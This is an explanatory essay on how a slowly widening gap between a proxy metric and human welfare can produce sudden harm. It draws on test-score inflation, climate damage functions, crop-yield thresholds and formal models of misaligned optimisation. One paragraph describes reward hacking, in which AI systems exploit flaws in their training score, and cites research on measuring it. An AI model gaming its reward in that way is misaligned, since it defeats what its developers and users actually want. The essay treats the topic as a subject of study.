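# How a slowly widening gap between a metric and human welfare can cause sudden harm

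## Why is the growth of a proxy gap a different question from the harm it does?

A proxy is a measurable quantity that people pursue in place of what they care about. Governments want children to learn, but learning is hard to observe, so education departments judge schools by test scores. Universities want good research, but its value can take decades to become clear, so hiring committees count publications. AI developers have the same problem, so they train their models on a score that stands in for what users want. Welfare, which the proxy replaces as the target, is how well people's lives go, including what nobody measures.

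Proxies are hard to avoid. John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023) point out in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* that people can't observe most abstract goals directly or foresee every consequence of rewarding a measure. They add that anyone who has to choose consistently between options ends up ranking them on some scale. Timing can also make a proxy necessary. A journal would like to know whether a study will replicate before accepting it, but Braganza (2022) observes in *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* that this information does not exist yet.

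Goodhart's law describes what tends to happen once people start chasing a proxy: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about monetary policy in 1975. The wording comes from Marilyn Strathern's 1997 article on university audits, which FORRT's glossary entry for researchers, *Goodhart's Law*, cites. According to John and colleagues, the mechanism requires only that rewards depend on the proxy and that there are ways to raise the proxy that do nothing for the goal. A teacher can raise scores by teaching mathematics well or by drilling the questions most likely to come up, and drilling often takes less effort.

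The paper's opening example is a bounty on rats in French colonial Hanoi. Officials paid one cent per tail. Residents delivered thousands of tails but left the tailless rats alive to breed, and some farmed rats for the money. The number of farmed rats grew throughout the bounty, but the city's rat population surged only when officials ended the scheme and the farmers released their now worthless animals.

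In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth imagines a department that maximises its publication count. Its research improves at first, but then the staff, who have limited time, stop caring about originality and flood the journals with variations of the same paper. Vincent Larivière, a researcher quoted in Dzieza's *AI research papers are getting better, and it's a big problem* (2026), similarly complains that treating publication counts as productivity has pulled real science towards small problems that are sure to yield something publishable. AI writing tools have made papers even easier to produce. Using data from three large preprint repositories, Kusumegi (2025) found that researchers who use language models post more manuscripts (up to 60% more, according to The Biologist's *AI won't fix a broken system*) and that complex language is becoming an unreliable sign of quality.

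Submission counts don't measure harm. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Is Growth Always Good News?* (2026) reports that submissions in the first quarter of 2026 rose by 81% at journals that had been receiving fewer than 15 a quarter, and by 20% at journals that had been receiving more than 1,500. This pattern could come from low-effort papers aimed at the journals least able to screen them, or from a healthy expansion of research in places that had little of it before. Even if someone showed that most of the extra papers were filler, we would still need to know how much harm a given amount of filler does. It might waste a few hours of editors' time, or it might leave doctors unable to trust the literature.

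Goodhart's law implies only that a proxy under pressure tends to diverge from the goal it stands for. John and colleagues stress that such pressure does not guarantee failure and that the divergence is often partial. Neth discusses a theorem on which everything the proxy leaves out eventually falls to its lowest possible level, but notes that the theorem gives no rate without substantial added assumptions. How fast the world drifts away from what people need is a separate question from how much a given amount of drift hurts them. The two are easy to confuse, for instance when reading the AI researcher Paul Christiano's picture of measurable goals slowly diverging from what people want.

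### Gap, damage and harm

The proxy gap at time *t*, written *g(t)*, is how far the pursuit of the proxy has moved the world from what welfare needs. It is measured in the units of whatever has changed. In a school, the gap might be the weekly hours that teachers have shifted from teaching the subject to drilling for tests. In science, it might be the number of papers that nobody has properly checked, and in a fishery, the tonnes of fish caught beyond what the stock can replace.

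American test data come close to measuring the growth of a proxy gap. Each state runs its own tests, which carry consequences for schools, while the National Assessment of Educational Progress, given to a national sample, carries few. When scores rise faster on the high-stakes test than on the low-stakes one, researchers call this test score inflation. Jacob (2007), in *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement*, found a good deal of it in several states. *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) compared the two kinds of test from 2009 to 2024, leaving out the pandemic interval. State results improved faster by about 0.05 standard deviations every two years (a standard deviation is a common measure of how widely pupils' scores spread). The gap grew unevenly, by 0.068 in 2009–11 and 0.009 in 2011–13. The increases over the five two-year periods to 2019 add up to roughly a quarter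 of a standard deviation, but this is only a rough guide because the set of comparable states kept changing.

This is a gap between two tests, and the national one is itself a proxy. Some of the difference may also be legitimate, since state tests follow what the state's schools teach, and Reardon and colleagues leave the cause open. But the example does show a gap measured in units of test scores. Its size, a quarter of a standard deviation, doesn't measure what the pupils lost, if they lost anything.

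The damage function, *D*, gives the amount of welfare lost at each size of the gap. Climate economists use the same kind of function to convert physical quantities, such as temperature and sea level, into losses in money. The National Academies' *Valuing Climate Damages* (2017) separates climate impacts, such as flooding or lower crop yields, from climate damages, which are the monetary value of the welfare lost to those impacts. Time is not a variable in such a function. Climate Interactive's *Economic impact of climate change in En-ROADS* warns users that the damage graph in its climate simulator has degrees on the horizontal axis instead of the years used on the other graphs.

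Harm at time *t* is then the damage function applied to the gap at that time:

*h(t) = D(g(t))*

Here *h* is a level. It says how much worse off people are at time *t* than they would be with no gap. To find how fast harm rises, apply the chain rule from calculus:

*h′(t) = D′(g(t)) × g′(t)*

The harm added each year equals the harm from each extra unit of gap multiplied by the number of units added that year. If schools add two hours of drill a year, and each further hour lowers welfare by three points, harm rises by six points a year. It would rise by twelve if schools added four hours a year, or if they still added two but each further hour lowered welfare by six points. A sudden rise in harm can therefore come from a gap that starts growing faster, a damage function that gets steeper, or both, in which case the effects multiply.

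The table shows a gap that grows by one unit a year for eighty years, under two invented damage functions. In the first, damage is proportional to the gap, and each unit lowers welfare by one point. In the second, the first 70 units do no harm, and each unit after that lowers welfare by eight points.

| Year | Gap (units) | Harm, proportional damage | Harm, damage flat to 70 and steep after |
|---|---|---|---|
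| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 35 | 35 | 35 | 0 |
| 70 | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| 72 | 72 | 72 | 16 |
| 75 | 75 | 75 | 40 |
| 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |

Both columns end at 80 and the gap never accelerates, but in the right-hand column all the harm occurs in the last ten years. Someone who checked welfare in year 70 would find nothing wrong, even though the gap would already be at seven-eighths of its final size.

If we keep the proportional function but have the gap stay at zero for seventy years and then grow by eight units a year, harm is 16 in year 72, 40 in year 75 and 80 in year 80. These are the same figures as in the right-hand column, so we can't tell from the harm alone which of the two happened. The remedies differ because a gap that widens slowly from the start can be measured and reduced during the seventy years before harm begins, while a gap that stays at zero until then can't.

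The formula holds only if a gap of a given size always does the same harm. That fails when the gap has been using something up, such as savings, a fish stock or the goodwill of overworked staff. Harm then also depends on how much is left, *b*, so the formula becomes *h = D(g, b)*. A fall in *b* can raise harm even in a year when the gap does not grow.

### Why the gap needs units of its own

The gap has to be defined separately from the welfare that people lose by chasing the proxy. If the gap were defined as that loss, *D(g)* would equal *g*, its slope would always be one, and the chain rule would reduce to *h′ = g′*. Harm would then, by definition, be sudden exactly when the gap widened suddenly.

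Machine-learning researchers often define the gap in roughly this way. Some do so when studying reward hacking, in which AI systems exploit flaws in the score that their developers train them on. A survey of the problem, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), defines the "proxy gap" as the true reward minus the proxy reward. *Better Call Reward* (2026), a paper on legal reasoning models, tracks a "regret gap", which is the gain in proxy reward since the start of training minus a scaled version of the gain in true reward. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) also uses the discrepancy between the proxy objective and the true goal. These measures are useful for catching a model that games its score, but less useful here because their definitions already include the true reward, which is the counterpart of welfare.

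The size of a proxy gap does not cleanly measure harm. Suppose the proxy reward rises from 50 to 90 while the true reward stays at 50. By Wang and colleagues' definition, a gap of 40 points has opened, although the true outcome is no worse. If the true reward instead falls from 50 to 10 while the proxy stays at 50, the gap is also 40 points, but the true outcome is 40 points worse.

Changing the units creates another difficulty, because it can change whether sudden harm appears to come from the gap's growth or from the damage function. Suppose a backlog of unreviewed cases doubles every year. The gap accelerates when measured in cases but grows by a steady one a year when measured in doublings, so the damage function has to bend more sharply in doublings to describe the same harm over time. With enough freedom in choosing units, one could make any damage function that always rises into a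 straight line.

I don't think this makes the distinction arbitrary, but it does mean we have to choose the units first. Someone should be able to count them without already knowing the harm, and preferably act on them too. For example, a ministry can count hours of drill and order fewer of them.

### What counts as abrupt

In mathematics, a function jumps if it skips from one value to another without passing through the values in between. Neither column of the table does that, and harm rarely has to jump to be sudden, because what matters to the people affected is whether they have time to do anything about it.

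Climate scientists have drawn a similar distinction. In a 2002 report, the US National Research Council defined a climate change as abrupt if it ran "faster than the cause". For policy purposes, the report also counted a change as abrupt if it came so quickly and unexpectedly that people or ecosystems struggled to adapt. The Council's *Abrupt Impacts of Climate Change* (2013) separated abrupt changes in the climate itself from abrupt impacts of gradual climate change. For example, the sea can rise slowly behind a wall for decades before it comes over the top, and thawing permafrost can leave a pipeline without firm ground. The 2013 report also notes that "abrupt" is relative to expectations, which mostly come from extending the recent past in a straight line.

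Springtime ozone over the Halley Bay station in Antarctica began to decline in the late 1960s and had fallen by nearly half by the mid-1980s. The decline took well over a decade, with no sudden drop, but the National Research Council still counts the ozone hole as abrupt because it appeared within a few years of chlorine overtaking nitrogen oxides in the lower polar stratosphere, and the response to it was slow by comparison. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, developed countries were to phase out most of the responsible chemicals by 1996, and scientists expected the hole to keep returning until late in the twenty-first century.

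Harm is abrupt when most of it arrives quickly compared with both the growth of the gap and the time people need to respond. In the right-hand column of the table, the harm takes ten years to arrive and the gap takes eighty years to grow, so the harm meets the first condition. Whether it meets the second depends on who has to respond. For a school system that needs fifteen years to rewrite its curriculum and retrain its teachers, the harm is abrupt. A regulator who notices in the first year and can halt the growth at once would limit the loss to about eight points, so the harm would not be abrupt for them.

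Three mechanisms can turn steady drift into sudden harm. The first is a buffer, a stock that absorbs the effects of the gap, so people feel little until it runs out and then feel a great deal. The second is limited capacity. A team that can process 100 cases a week can handle 90, but if it gets 105, it falls further behind every week. The third is self-reinforcing decline, in which the damage widens the gap, and past a certain point things keep getting worse even if the original pressure stops growing.

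## What shapes can a damage function take, and how well are they known?

How suddenly people feel the effects of these mechanisms depends on the shape of the damage function. To compare shapes, suppose that a gap grows by one unit a year for 100 years and that harm reaches 100 points in the final year under every function.

### Four shapes

The simplest damage function is proportional, *D(g) = g*. Every unit of gap adds the same amount of harm, so half the harm falls in the first fifty years and half in the last fifty.

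In a power law, harm grows with the gap raised to some exponent *p*:

*D(g) = 100 × (g/100)^p*

Doubling the gap multiplies the harm by 2^p, which is 4 for a square and 128 for a seventh power. Harm reaches half its final level in year 100 × (1/2)^(1/p). For the square, that is year 71, so the other half is added in the last 29 years. For the seventh power, it is year 91, so the other half is added in the last 9 years.

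A power law has no threshold, however steep it gets. If harm grows as the square of the gap, the last 29% of the gap's growth causes half the harm, whether the gap has been growing for ten years or a thousand. People in year 100 of the seventh-power curve might think they had just crossed a threshold. But if the gap kept growing for another century, harm would reach 12,800 points, and the first century would look flat on a graph.

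Hurricane damage may follow a power law this steep. Basic physics suggests that damage should rise with the cube of wind speed, but Nordhaus (2010), in *The Economics of Hurricanes and Implications of Global Warming*, found that US losses rise with the ninth power. A wind 10% stronger does 33% more damage if damage follows the cube and 136% more if it follows the ninth power. Bouwer and Botzen (2011), in *How sensitive are US hurricane damages to climate?*, reply that the ninth power is considerably higher than other findings. Murnane and Elsner (2012), in *Maximum wind speeds and US hurricane losses*, fit an exponential curve instead, in which each extra unit of wind speed multiplies losses by the same factor. Researchers still disagree about the shape even though hurricanes recur every year and their losses can be counted, so we should expect to know much less about the damage from drilling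 for tests or from unchecked papers.

Power laws never level off, but harm often has a ceiling, since a farmer can't lose more than the whole crop. An S-curve, or logistic function, has one:

*D(g) = M / (1 + e^(−(g − m)/s))*

Here *M* is the ceiling, *m* is the midpoint, where harm is half the ceiling, and *s* is the scale, which sets how gradual the rise is. With a ceiling of 100, a midpoint of 70 and a scale of 2, harm is below 1 point in year 60, 50 points in year 70 and above 99 in year 80. Setting the formula equal to 10 and then to 90 and solving for *g* gives 70 − 2 ln 9 and 70 + 2 ln 9, or about 65.6 and 74.4. Harm therefore climbs from 10% to 90% of its ceiling in about 9 years, after staying below 10% for the first 65.

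A step is the extreme case, in which harm is zero until the gap reaches some value and then jumps to its full level. An S-curve approaches a step as its scale shrinks towards zero.

Damage to a single object can come close to a step function, as when a roof stays on until the wind tears it off. A town has thousands of roofs of different strengths, so its losses build up gradually as the wind strengthens. Adding up many steps with different thresholds can produce an S-curve, which gets wider as the thresholds spread out. A school district could likewise decline gradually even if each school failed suddenly, as long as the schools failed at different amounts of test drill. For a whole society to fail in a single step, something has to make its parts fail together, such as a bank or supplier they all depend on.

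Damage functions can take other shapes. For instance, waiting times grow without limit as a system approaches full capacity. But these four shapes are enough to show how much the path of harm can vary.

| Year | Proportional | Squared | Seventh power | S-curve | Step at 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 50 | 25 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 65 | 65 | 42 | 5 | 8 | 0 |
| 70 | 70 | 49 | 8 | 50 | 100 |
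| 75 | 75 | 56 | 13 | 92 | 100 |
| 90 | 90 | 81 | 48 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Halfway through the century, harm is 1 point or less in all three right-hand columns. Under the seventh-power function, harm later takes 27 years to rise from 10% to 90% of its final level, about three times as long as under the S-curve.

### How long the transition takes

Suppose the steep zone of a damage function runs from *g₁* to *g₂*, and the gap grows at a constant rate *r*. Starting from zero, the gap enters the zone at time *g₁/r* and leaves it at time *g₂/r*, so

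*duration of the transition = (g₂ − g₁) / r*

The duration of the transition is the width of the steep zone divided by the gap's growth rate. For an S-curve, the width between 10% and 90% of maximum damage is 2 ln 9, or about 4.4, times the scale. With a scale of 2, the zone is about 8.8 units wide, so a gap growing by one unit a year crosses it in about 8.8 years.

The rule doesn't include the ceiling or the midpoint. Doubling the ceiling doubles the harm done in the same time, and a later midpoint only delays the start.

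If the gap grew half as fast, the transition would take nearly 18 years, long enough for the school system that needs fifteen years to respond, provided it noticed the trouble at the start. The quiet period would also be longer, with the midpoint in year 140 instead of year 70. The transition would still take up about 9% of the time in which the gap grows by 100 units. When the gap grows steadily, the shape of the curve alone determines how sudden the harm is relative to the gap's growth, but whether people have time to respond also depends on the growth rate.

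Under the rule, harm depends only on the size of the gap, *g*, but sometimes it also depends on how fast the gap grows, *g′*. According to Science Media Center Germany's *Was kostet der Klimawandel?* (2026), a fact sheet on the costs of climate change, fast change costs more than slow change because owners have to replace infrastructure sooner and lose more of what they invested in it. In such cases, a faster-growing gap both shortens the transition and raises the harm at each point along it.

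### Guessing the steep part from the flat part

People usually want to know the shape of a damage function before they reach its steep part, but the flat part provides little evidence of it. Far below its midpoint, an S-curve is almost identical to the exponential *M × e^((g − m)/s)*, where *g* is the gap, *M* is the ceiling, *m* is the midpoint and *s* sets how gradually the curve rises. A higher ceiling and a later midpoint can cancel out in this expression, so curves with different ceilings and midpoints can look almost the same on the flat part.

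The S-curve above has a ceiling of 100 and a midpoint of 70. A second S-curve has the same scale, but a ceiling of 1,000 and a midpoint of 74.6. In year 60, harm is 0.67 points under both. In year 80, it is 99 points under the first and 937 under the second. To tell the curves apart from yearly measurements of welfare up to year 60, someone would have to detect differences of less than a hundredth of a point.

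Climate economists have studied damage functions more than anyone else. Their functions measure damage from global warming since pre-industrial times rather than from a proxy gap, but they too have to estimate a curve from data on its early part. Nordhaus built the best-known model of this kind, DICE (the Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy). The Economist's *Climate change presents major challenges in calculating its true costs* reports that he called the damage function "terra incognita". In 1991 he estimated that 3 °C of warming would cause a loss of 1–2% of world GDP, and he described that figure as an "informed hunch".

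His 2008 version of DICE used a squared form. Weitzman (2010), in *GHG Targets as Insurance Against Catastrophic Climate Damages*, writes it as the share of consumption that remains after warming of *T* degrees:

*C(T) = 1 / (1 + (T/20.46)²)*

Weitzman, a Harvard economist, pointed out that modellers had fitted such curves to small amounts of warming, up to about 2.5 °C, and never meant them for large ones. At 18 °C the formula gives a loss of only 44%, which he found far too low. His own version has one more term:

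*C(T) = 1 / (1 + (T/20.46)² + (T/6.081)^6.754)*

At 3 °C the squared term is 0.0215, so the loss in Nordhaus's function is 1 − 1/1.0215, or 2.1%. Weitzman's extra term adds 0.0085, which raises the loss to 2.9%. At 6 °C the squared term is 0.086 and the loss in Nordhaus's function is 7.9%, but Weitzman's extra term is 0.913, which raises the loss to 50%.

*Policies, Projections, and the Social Cost of Carbon* (Barrage and Nordhaus, 2023) sets the loss of output in the latest DICE model at 0.003467 × *T*², with a coefficient almost double that of the 2016 model.

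| Warming | Nordhaus 2008 | Weitzman | Barrage and Nordhaus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 °C | 0.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| 3 °C | 2.1% | 2.9% | 3.1% |
| 4 °C | 3.7% | 8.9% | 5.5% |
| 6 °C | 7.9% | 50% | 12.5% |

The new function gives a slightly larger loss than Weitzman's at 3 °C and a quarter of his at 6 °C. Barrage and Nordhaus calibrated it only for 1 to 4 °C, so they put a "warning label" on large temperature increases. The 6 °C loss is an extrapolation, and it is four times the 3 °C loss only because the function squares the temperature. The 3 °C loss of 3.12% also rests partly on judgement. Published damage studies account for 1.62 percentage points of it and a study of climate tipping points for another point. The modellers added the remaining half point to allow for effects that the studies left out.

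The steep part of Weitzman's function is also an assumption. He proposed losses of 50% at 6 °C and 99% at 12 °C, then chose the exponent 6.754 and the scale 6.081 to make the curve pass through both points. "All damage functions are made up", he wrote, especially for extreme situations. He wanted to test how much the choice of function matters. For a greenhouse-gas concentration equivalent to 750 parts per million of carbon dioxide, he calculated a 19% chance of losing more than half of consumption under his function, and about 0.1% under the squared one.

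Harm can arrive gradually even when the damage curve is steep. Weitzman's loss rises from 10% to 90% between about 4.1 and 8.4 °C. If the world warmed by 0.3 °C a decade, the transition would take about 140 years by the rule above. He likens the bend near 6 °C to a tipping point, but it is only a threshold, because damage in his formula doesn't cause further damage. Still, 140 years may be too short to undo the warming. Weitzman cites calculations in which roughly 70% of the peak excess carbon dioxide remains in the air a century after emissions stop.

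### Newer estimates

Recent work has made even the early part of the climate damage curve less certain. Bilal and Känzig's *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change* (November 2024) estimated that 1 °C of warming cuts world GDP by 12%. A later abstract of the paper, which the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published in 2026, gives a long-run loss of over 20%. In the latest version of DICE, by contrast, warming from 1 to 2 °C reduces output by about 1%.

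Bilal and Känzig estimate such large losses because they use natural swings in global temperature, which track extreme weather more closely than a single country's temperature does. The EDHEC Climate Institute, a research centre at a French business school, considers this a useful check on whether country-level studies miss shocks that hit many places at once, but warns that a single global figure hides differences between places.

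Another large estimate did not hold up under scrutiny. In April 2024, Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research projected in *Nature* that climate change would lower world income 19% by 2049. They also projected a 62% loss of GDP by 2100, which critics cited by Retraction Watch (2025) said was about three times similar earlier estimates. EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn't broken* recounts that the Network for Greening the Financial System, a forum of central banks and supervisors, based its updated damage scenarios on the paper.

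The critics then showed that the result was sensitive to a single country, Uzbekistan, whose economic data for 1995–1999 contained errors. The paper's authors retracted it in December 2025. According to their notice, reproduced in Scimex's *Climate change is set to drop the world's income by 19%*, correcting the data and allowing for correlations between regions widened the range for mid-century losses from 11–29% to 6–31% and lowered the central estimate from 19% to 17%. One of the critics, Christof Schötz, told Retraction Watch that the revision still ignores strong correlations between distant regions in the same economic zone. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research announced that the authors would submit a new version for peer review.

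The retraction affects later work too. *Reconsidering the macroeconomic damage of severe warming* (Neal, Newell and Pitman, 2025) added global weather to three existing models, and the projected loss by 2100 under high emissions rose from about 11% to 40%. One of the three was the model from the retracted paper, according to a summary by Altiorem, an online library of sustainable-finance research.

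A newer dispute concerns the cost of heat waves. In *A $28 Trillion Mistake*, the commentator Roger Pielke Jr. (2026) alleges major errors in two papers by Callahan and Mankin and calls for both to be retracted. He draws on a reanalysis by two statisticians in *Science Advances*, but the case for retraction is his own and is contested.

Pooling many estimates doesn't solve these problems. In *A meta analysis of the total economic impact of climate change*, Tol (2023) reports that an earlier review seems to have misread some papers and counted some estimates twice.

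These figures aren't strictly comparable, since some are losses per degree and others are losses by a certain date. The statistical studies all draw on a few decades in which the world warmed by far less than 3 °C. Even if they established how large the damage is at low warming, the damage at 6 °C could still be unknown.

### A threshold that researchers measured

Measuring a threshold takes many observations on both sides of it. For *Nonlinear temperature effects indicate severe damages to U.S. crop yields* (2009), Schlenker and Roberts collected 105,981 annual maize yields from counties in the eastern United States between 1950 and 2005. They used a weather grid with squares 2.5 miles wide to estimate how long each county's cropland had spent at each degree of temperature from March to August. They then compared each county with itself in other years, allowing for rainfall and improvements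 in farming.

They fitted three curves to see whether the choice of curve affected the result. One had a separate effect for each three-degree band, one was a flexible polynomial, and one was made of straight segments. In all three, yields rose gently with temperature up to 29 °C and fell much more steeply above it. Replacing one full day at 29 °C with a full day at 40 °C lowered the whole year's yield by about 7%. The threshold was 30 °C for soybeans and 32 °C for cotton.

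The maize threshold was about the same in 1950–1977 as in 1978–2005, although average yields roughly doubled between the two periods. Comparing hot counties with cool ones gave much the same curve as comparing hot years with cool ones. Schlenker and Roberts take this as a sign that farmers in hot places had found few ways to protect maize from extreme heat. They also tested the curves by fitting them to 48 of the 56 years and predicting the other eight, 1,000 times with different years. The predictions were more accurate than those of earlier statistical models.

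Using average temperatures would have made the threshold harder to detect. A day spent half at 20 °C and half at 34 °C has the same average as a day spent entirely at 27 °C, but only the first exposes maize to harmful heat. Under slow warming, a straight-line model based on average temperature predicts that yields of the three crops will change by between −16% and +3% by the end of this century, while the models with a threshold predict losses of 30–46%. Actual losses could be smaller, because the projections keep crops where they grow now and leave out the possible benefit of extra carbon dioxide and any new heat-tolerant varieties.

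Averages can also mislead for whole economies. In *Climate shift uncertainty and economic damages*, a working paper from November 2026, Fillon, Linsenmeier and Wagner project damage from the response of economic growth to daily temperatures in 1,659 regions. Projections usually add the same annual warming to every day, but seasons warm by different amounts. Allowing for this lowers projected annual growth at mid-century by a further 0.052 percentage points, about 16% of the damage that the simpler method finds. Similarly, an education ministry that recorded only the average hours of drill across its schools could miss a threshold, because some schools would be far above the average.

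A sharp bend in a damage function can still produce gradual harm. Maize suffers once the temperature passes 29 °C, and a warming climate pushes more hours of the season past that point over the years. Losses over decades therefore build up more smoothly than the curve for a single hot day would suggest, as damage does across a town whose roofs differ in strength.

A threshold can also shift with other conditions. Schlenker and Roberts found that maize yields fell less steeply above 29 °C where June and July had been wetter. In *Integrating tipping point concepts across diverse systems*, Abrams, Pereira and colleagues give the example of the Amazon rainforest, whose stability depends on temperature, rainfall, dry-season intensity and deforestation. The critical level of each factor changes with the others, which is partly why exact thresholds are hard to find in data. Similarly, schools that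 coped with ten hours of drill a week when fully staffed might not cope after losing a fifth of their teachers.

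## What do formal models of proxy optimisation say about how suddenly welfare falls?

In the examples so far, the gap grew at a rate fixed in advance. Formal models instead describe an optimiser, a person or system that keeps changing the world to raise the proxy, and show the consequences. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) presents one such model, which several later papers extend or criticise.

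In the model, the state of the world *s* is a list of numbers, one for each attribute that people care about. Welfare rises whenever one attribute rises and the others stay the same. Each attribute has a minimum value. Resources are limited, so a state is feasible only if its cost *C(s)* is zero or less, and raising any attribute raises the cost. Once the optimiser has used all the resources, it can raise one attribute only by lowering another.

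The proxy mentions only some of the attributes, and the optimiser moves the world continuously:

*s(t) = s(0) + ∫₀ᵗ f(u) du*

Here *f* gives the direction and speed of change at each moment. The only conditions on *f* are that every state along the way is feasible and that the proxy approaches its highest feasible value in the long run.

### Where the optimiser ends up

By Theorem 1, if the world settles into a final state, every attribute that the proxy leaves out is at its minimum there. If one of them, such as the diversity of articles on a news site, were still above its minimum, the optimiser could lower it slightly without reducing the proxy and use the freed resources to increase an attribute that the proxy includes. The proxy would then rise, so the state could not have been final.

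People may still be better off in the final state than at the start. Theorem 2 therefore considers welfare, and it adds a further condition. For any welfare level *u*, the set of states that require no more than the available resources and give welfare of at least *u* must be compact, which here means that it includes its boundary and does not stretch to infinity. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that requires too many resources or gives welfare below *u*. Strongly diminishing returns are one way to meet this condition.

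Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, if compactness holds, optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes welfare down to *u* or lower, however low *u* is, provided that some unmentioned attribute can fall far enough. Because the set is compact, one of its states has the highest proxy score in the set. From that state, the optimiser can make the same trade as before, lowering an unmentioned attribute a little to raise a mentioned one, which gives a still higher score. The highest scores therefore lie outside the set, and an optimiser that approaches them has to leave the set for good. They also prove the converse, that without compactness there is a proxy and a path on which welfare keeps returning to *u* or above.

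### A recommender system, year by year

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. Welfare is the sum of four attributes that people care about: ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Users have limited attention and the page has limited space, so the squares of the attributes can add up to at most 100. Diversity and well-being are hard to measure, so the designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy.

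Suppose that in this example the two measured attributes both equal *a* and the two unmeasured ones both equal *c*. When the system uses all its resources, 2*a*² + 2*c*² = 100, so *a*² + *c*² = 50. Let *a* start at 2, which makes *c* 6.78, and rise by 0.5 a year.

| Year | Measured attributes (*a*) | Unmeasured attributes (*c*) | Welfare (2*a* + 2*c*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 6.78 | 17.6 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 6.14 | 19.3 |
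| 6 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| 8 | 6 | 3.74 | 19.5 |
| 9 | 6.5 | 2.78 | 18.6 |
| 10 | 7 | 1 | 16 |
| 10.14 | 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 |

Welfare rises for six years and stays above its starting level for nine and a half, then falls below it for the last seven months. Three-quarters of the decline from the peak comes in the last fourteen months.

The proxy rises at a steady pace, but each equal gain uses up more of the unmeasured attributes than the last. Raising *a* from 6 to 6.5 lowers *c* by 0.96, raising it from 6.5 to 7 lowers *c* by 1.78, and raising it by the final 0.07 lowers *c* by 1. The loss accelerates because lowering *c* from 5 to 4 frees 9 units of the squared budget (25 − 16), while lowering it from 1 to 0 frees only one. The slope, *dc/da = −a/c*, grows in magnitude without limit as *c* approaches zero.

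Welfare peaks when *c* is 5, so after the peak we can measure the proxy gap as 5 − *c*. The first unit of gap takes about 20 months to open and lowers welfare by 0.34 points. The fifth unit takes about seven weeks and lowers welfare by 1.86 points. Welfare therefore falls about 64 times as fast during the fifth unit as during the first, because the gap grows nearly 12 times as fast and the fifth unit does 5.5 times as much harm. Most of the suddenness in this example comes from the gap's faster growth, although the optimiser does not change.

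The speed-up depends on the proxy rising steadily, as it might if managers demanded the same increase every year. The model also allows the system to move through the possible combinations of *a* and *c* at a constant speed, in which case *c* would fall only 41% faster at the end than at the peak. Proxy gains would then get smaller each year, and the long quiet period followed by a rapid fall would mostly disappear.

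Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell present the example as meeting the conditions of Theorem 2, but it does not fully meet them. The theorem requires resource use to rise with every attribute. In the example, resource use depends on the square of each attribute, so it also rises as an attribute goes further below zero. Lowering diversity to −3 would use as much of the budget as raising it to 3, so the optimiser stops at zero and welfare ends at 14.1 instead of falling without limit.

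### The same decline under three welfare functions

Now suppose *c* falls from 5 by 0.5 a year and the freed resources go to *a*. The gap then grows steadily, so any sudden fall in welfare has to come from the damage function.

The first column of welfare figures below uses the sum of the attributes, as before. The second uses logarithms, so that an attribute matters more the less of it is left:

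*W = 20 + 10 ln(a/5) + 10 ln(c/5)*

At the peak, this gives the same welfare as the sum, and a small change in either attribute has the same effect as it does under the sum. In the last column, welfare equals the sum while *c* is at least 2 and drops to zero below that, as if users left the site once it became too hostile.

| Year | *c* | Linear | Logarithmic | Collapse below 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
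| 0 | 5 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 4 | 19.7 | 19.3 | 19.7 |
| 4 | 3 | 18.8 | 17.4 | 18.8 |
| 6 | 2 | 17.6 | 13.9 | 17.6 |
| 7 | 1.5 | 16.8 | 11.2 | 0 |
| 8 | 1 | 16 | 7.3 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.5 | 15.1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 14.1 | falls without limit | 0 |

Under the linear function, people never lose more than one point a year. Under the logarithmic function, they lose 0.7 points in the first two years and 6.9 in the ninth. Under the third function, their welfare figures are exactly the same as under the linear function until just after year 6, when they lose everything.

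Theorem 1 gives the same result in all three cases, that *c* ends at zero, because welfare does not appear in the theorem. Someone who knew only that the unmeasured attributes were heading for their minimum could not tell which column described their situation.

Both causes of a sudden fall can also operate together. If *c* falls steadily, welfare under the logarithmic function takes three years to fall the 13.5 points between *c* = 2 and *c* = 0.5. If the proxy rises steadily instead, as in the earlier table, the same fall takes about six and a half months.

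### Neth's objections and alternatives

Neth accepts Theorem 1 but argues that Theorem 2 doesn't explain why pursuing proxies goes wrong. One problem is that Theorem 2 guarantees a loss only if some attribute left out of the proxy can fall far enough, and in a given case it might not. In his example, people care about happiness *x* and beauty *y*, and welfare is their sum. Feasible states satisfy 2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ 20, and neither attribute can go below zero. An optimiser that counts only happiness ends at *x* ≈ 4.25 and *y* = 0. For people who started with 3 of each, welfare falls from 6 to about 4.25. For people who started with 2 of each, it rises slightly, from 4 to about 4.25, because they had only 2 units of beauty to lose.

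Compactness also excludes any welfare function with a worst possible level. If welfare has a floor, every feasible state is at or above it, so the set that must be compact contains all feasible states. That set is unbounded because it includes states with ever more negative attribute values. Neth gives the example of a welfare function that applies an S-curve to the sum *x* + *y*. The S-curve changes neither the ranking of states nor where the optimiser ends up, but the theorem no longer applies. This is a serious restriction for studying sudden harm, because there is often a limit to how bad harm can get.

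Neth proposes replacing compactness with two other conditions. Minimal Balance holds if, in every feasible state with the highest possible welfare, at least one unmentioned attribute is above its minimum. When it holds, an optimiser that settles into a final state can't reach the highest possible welfare (Theorem 1), although it may still raise welfare above its present level.

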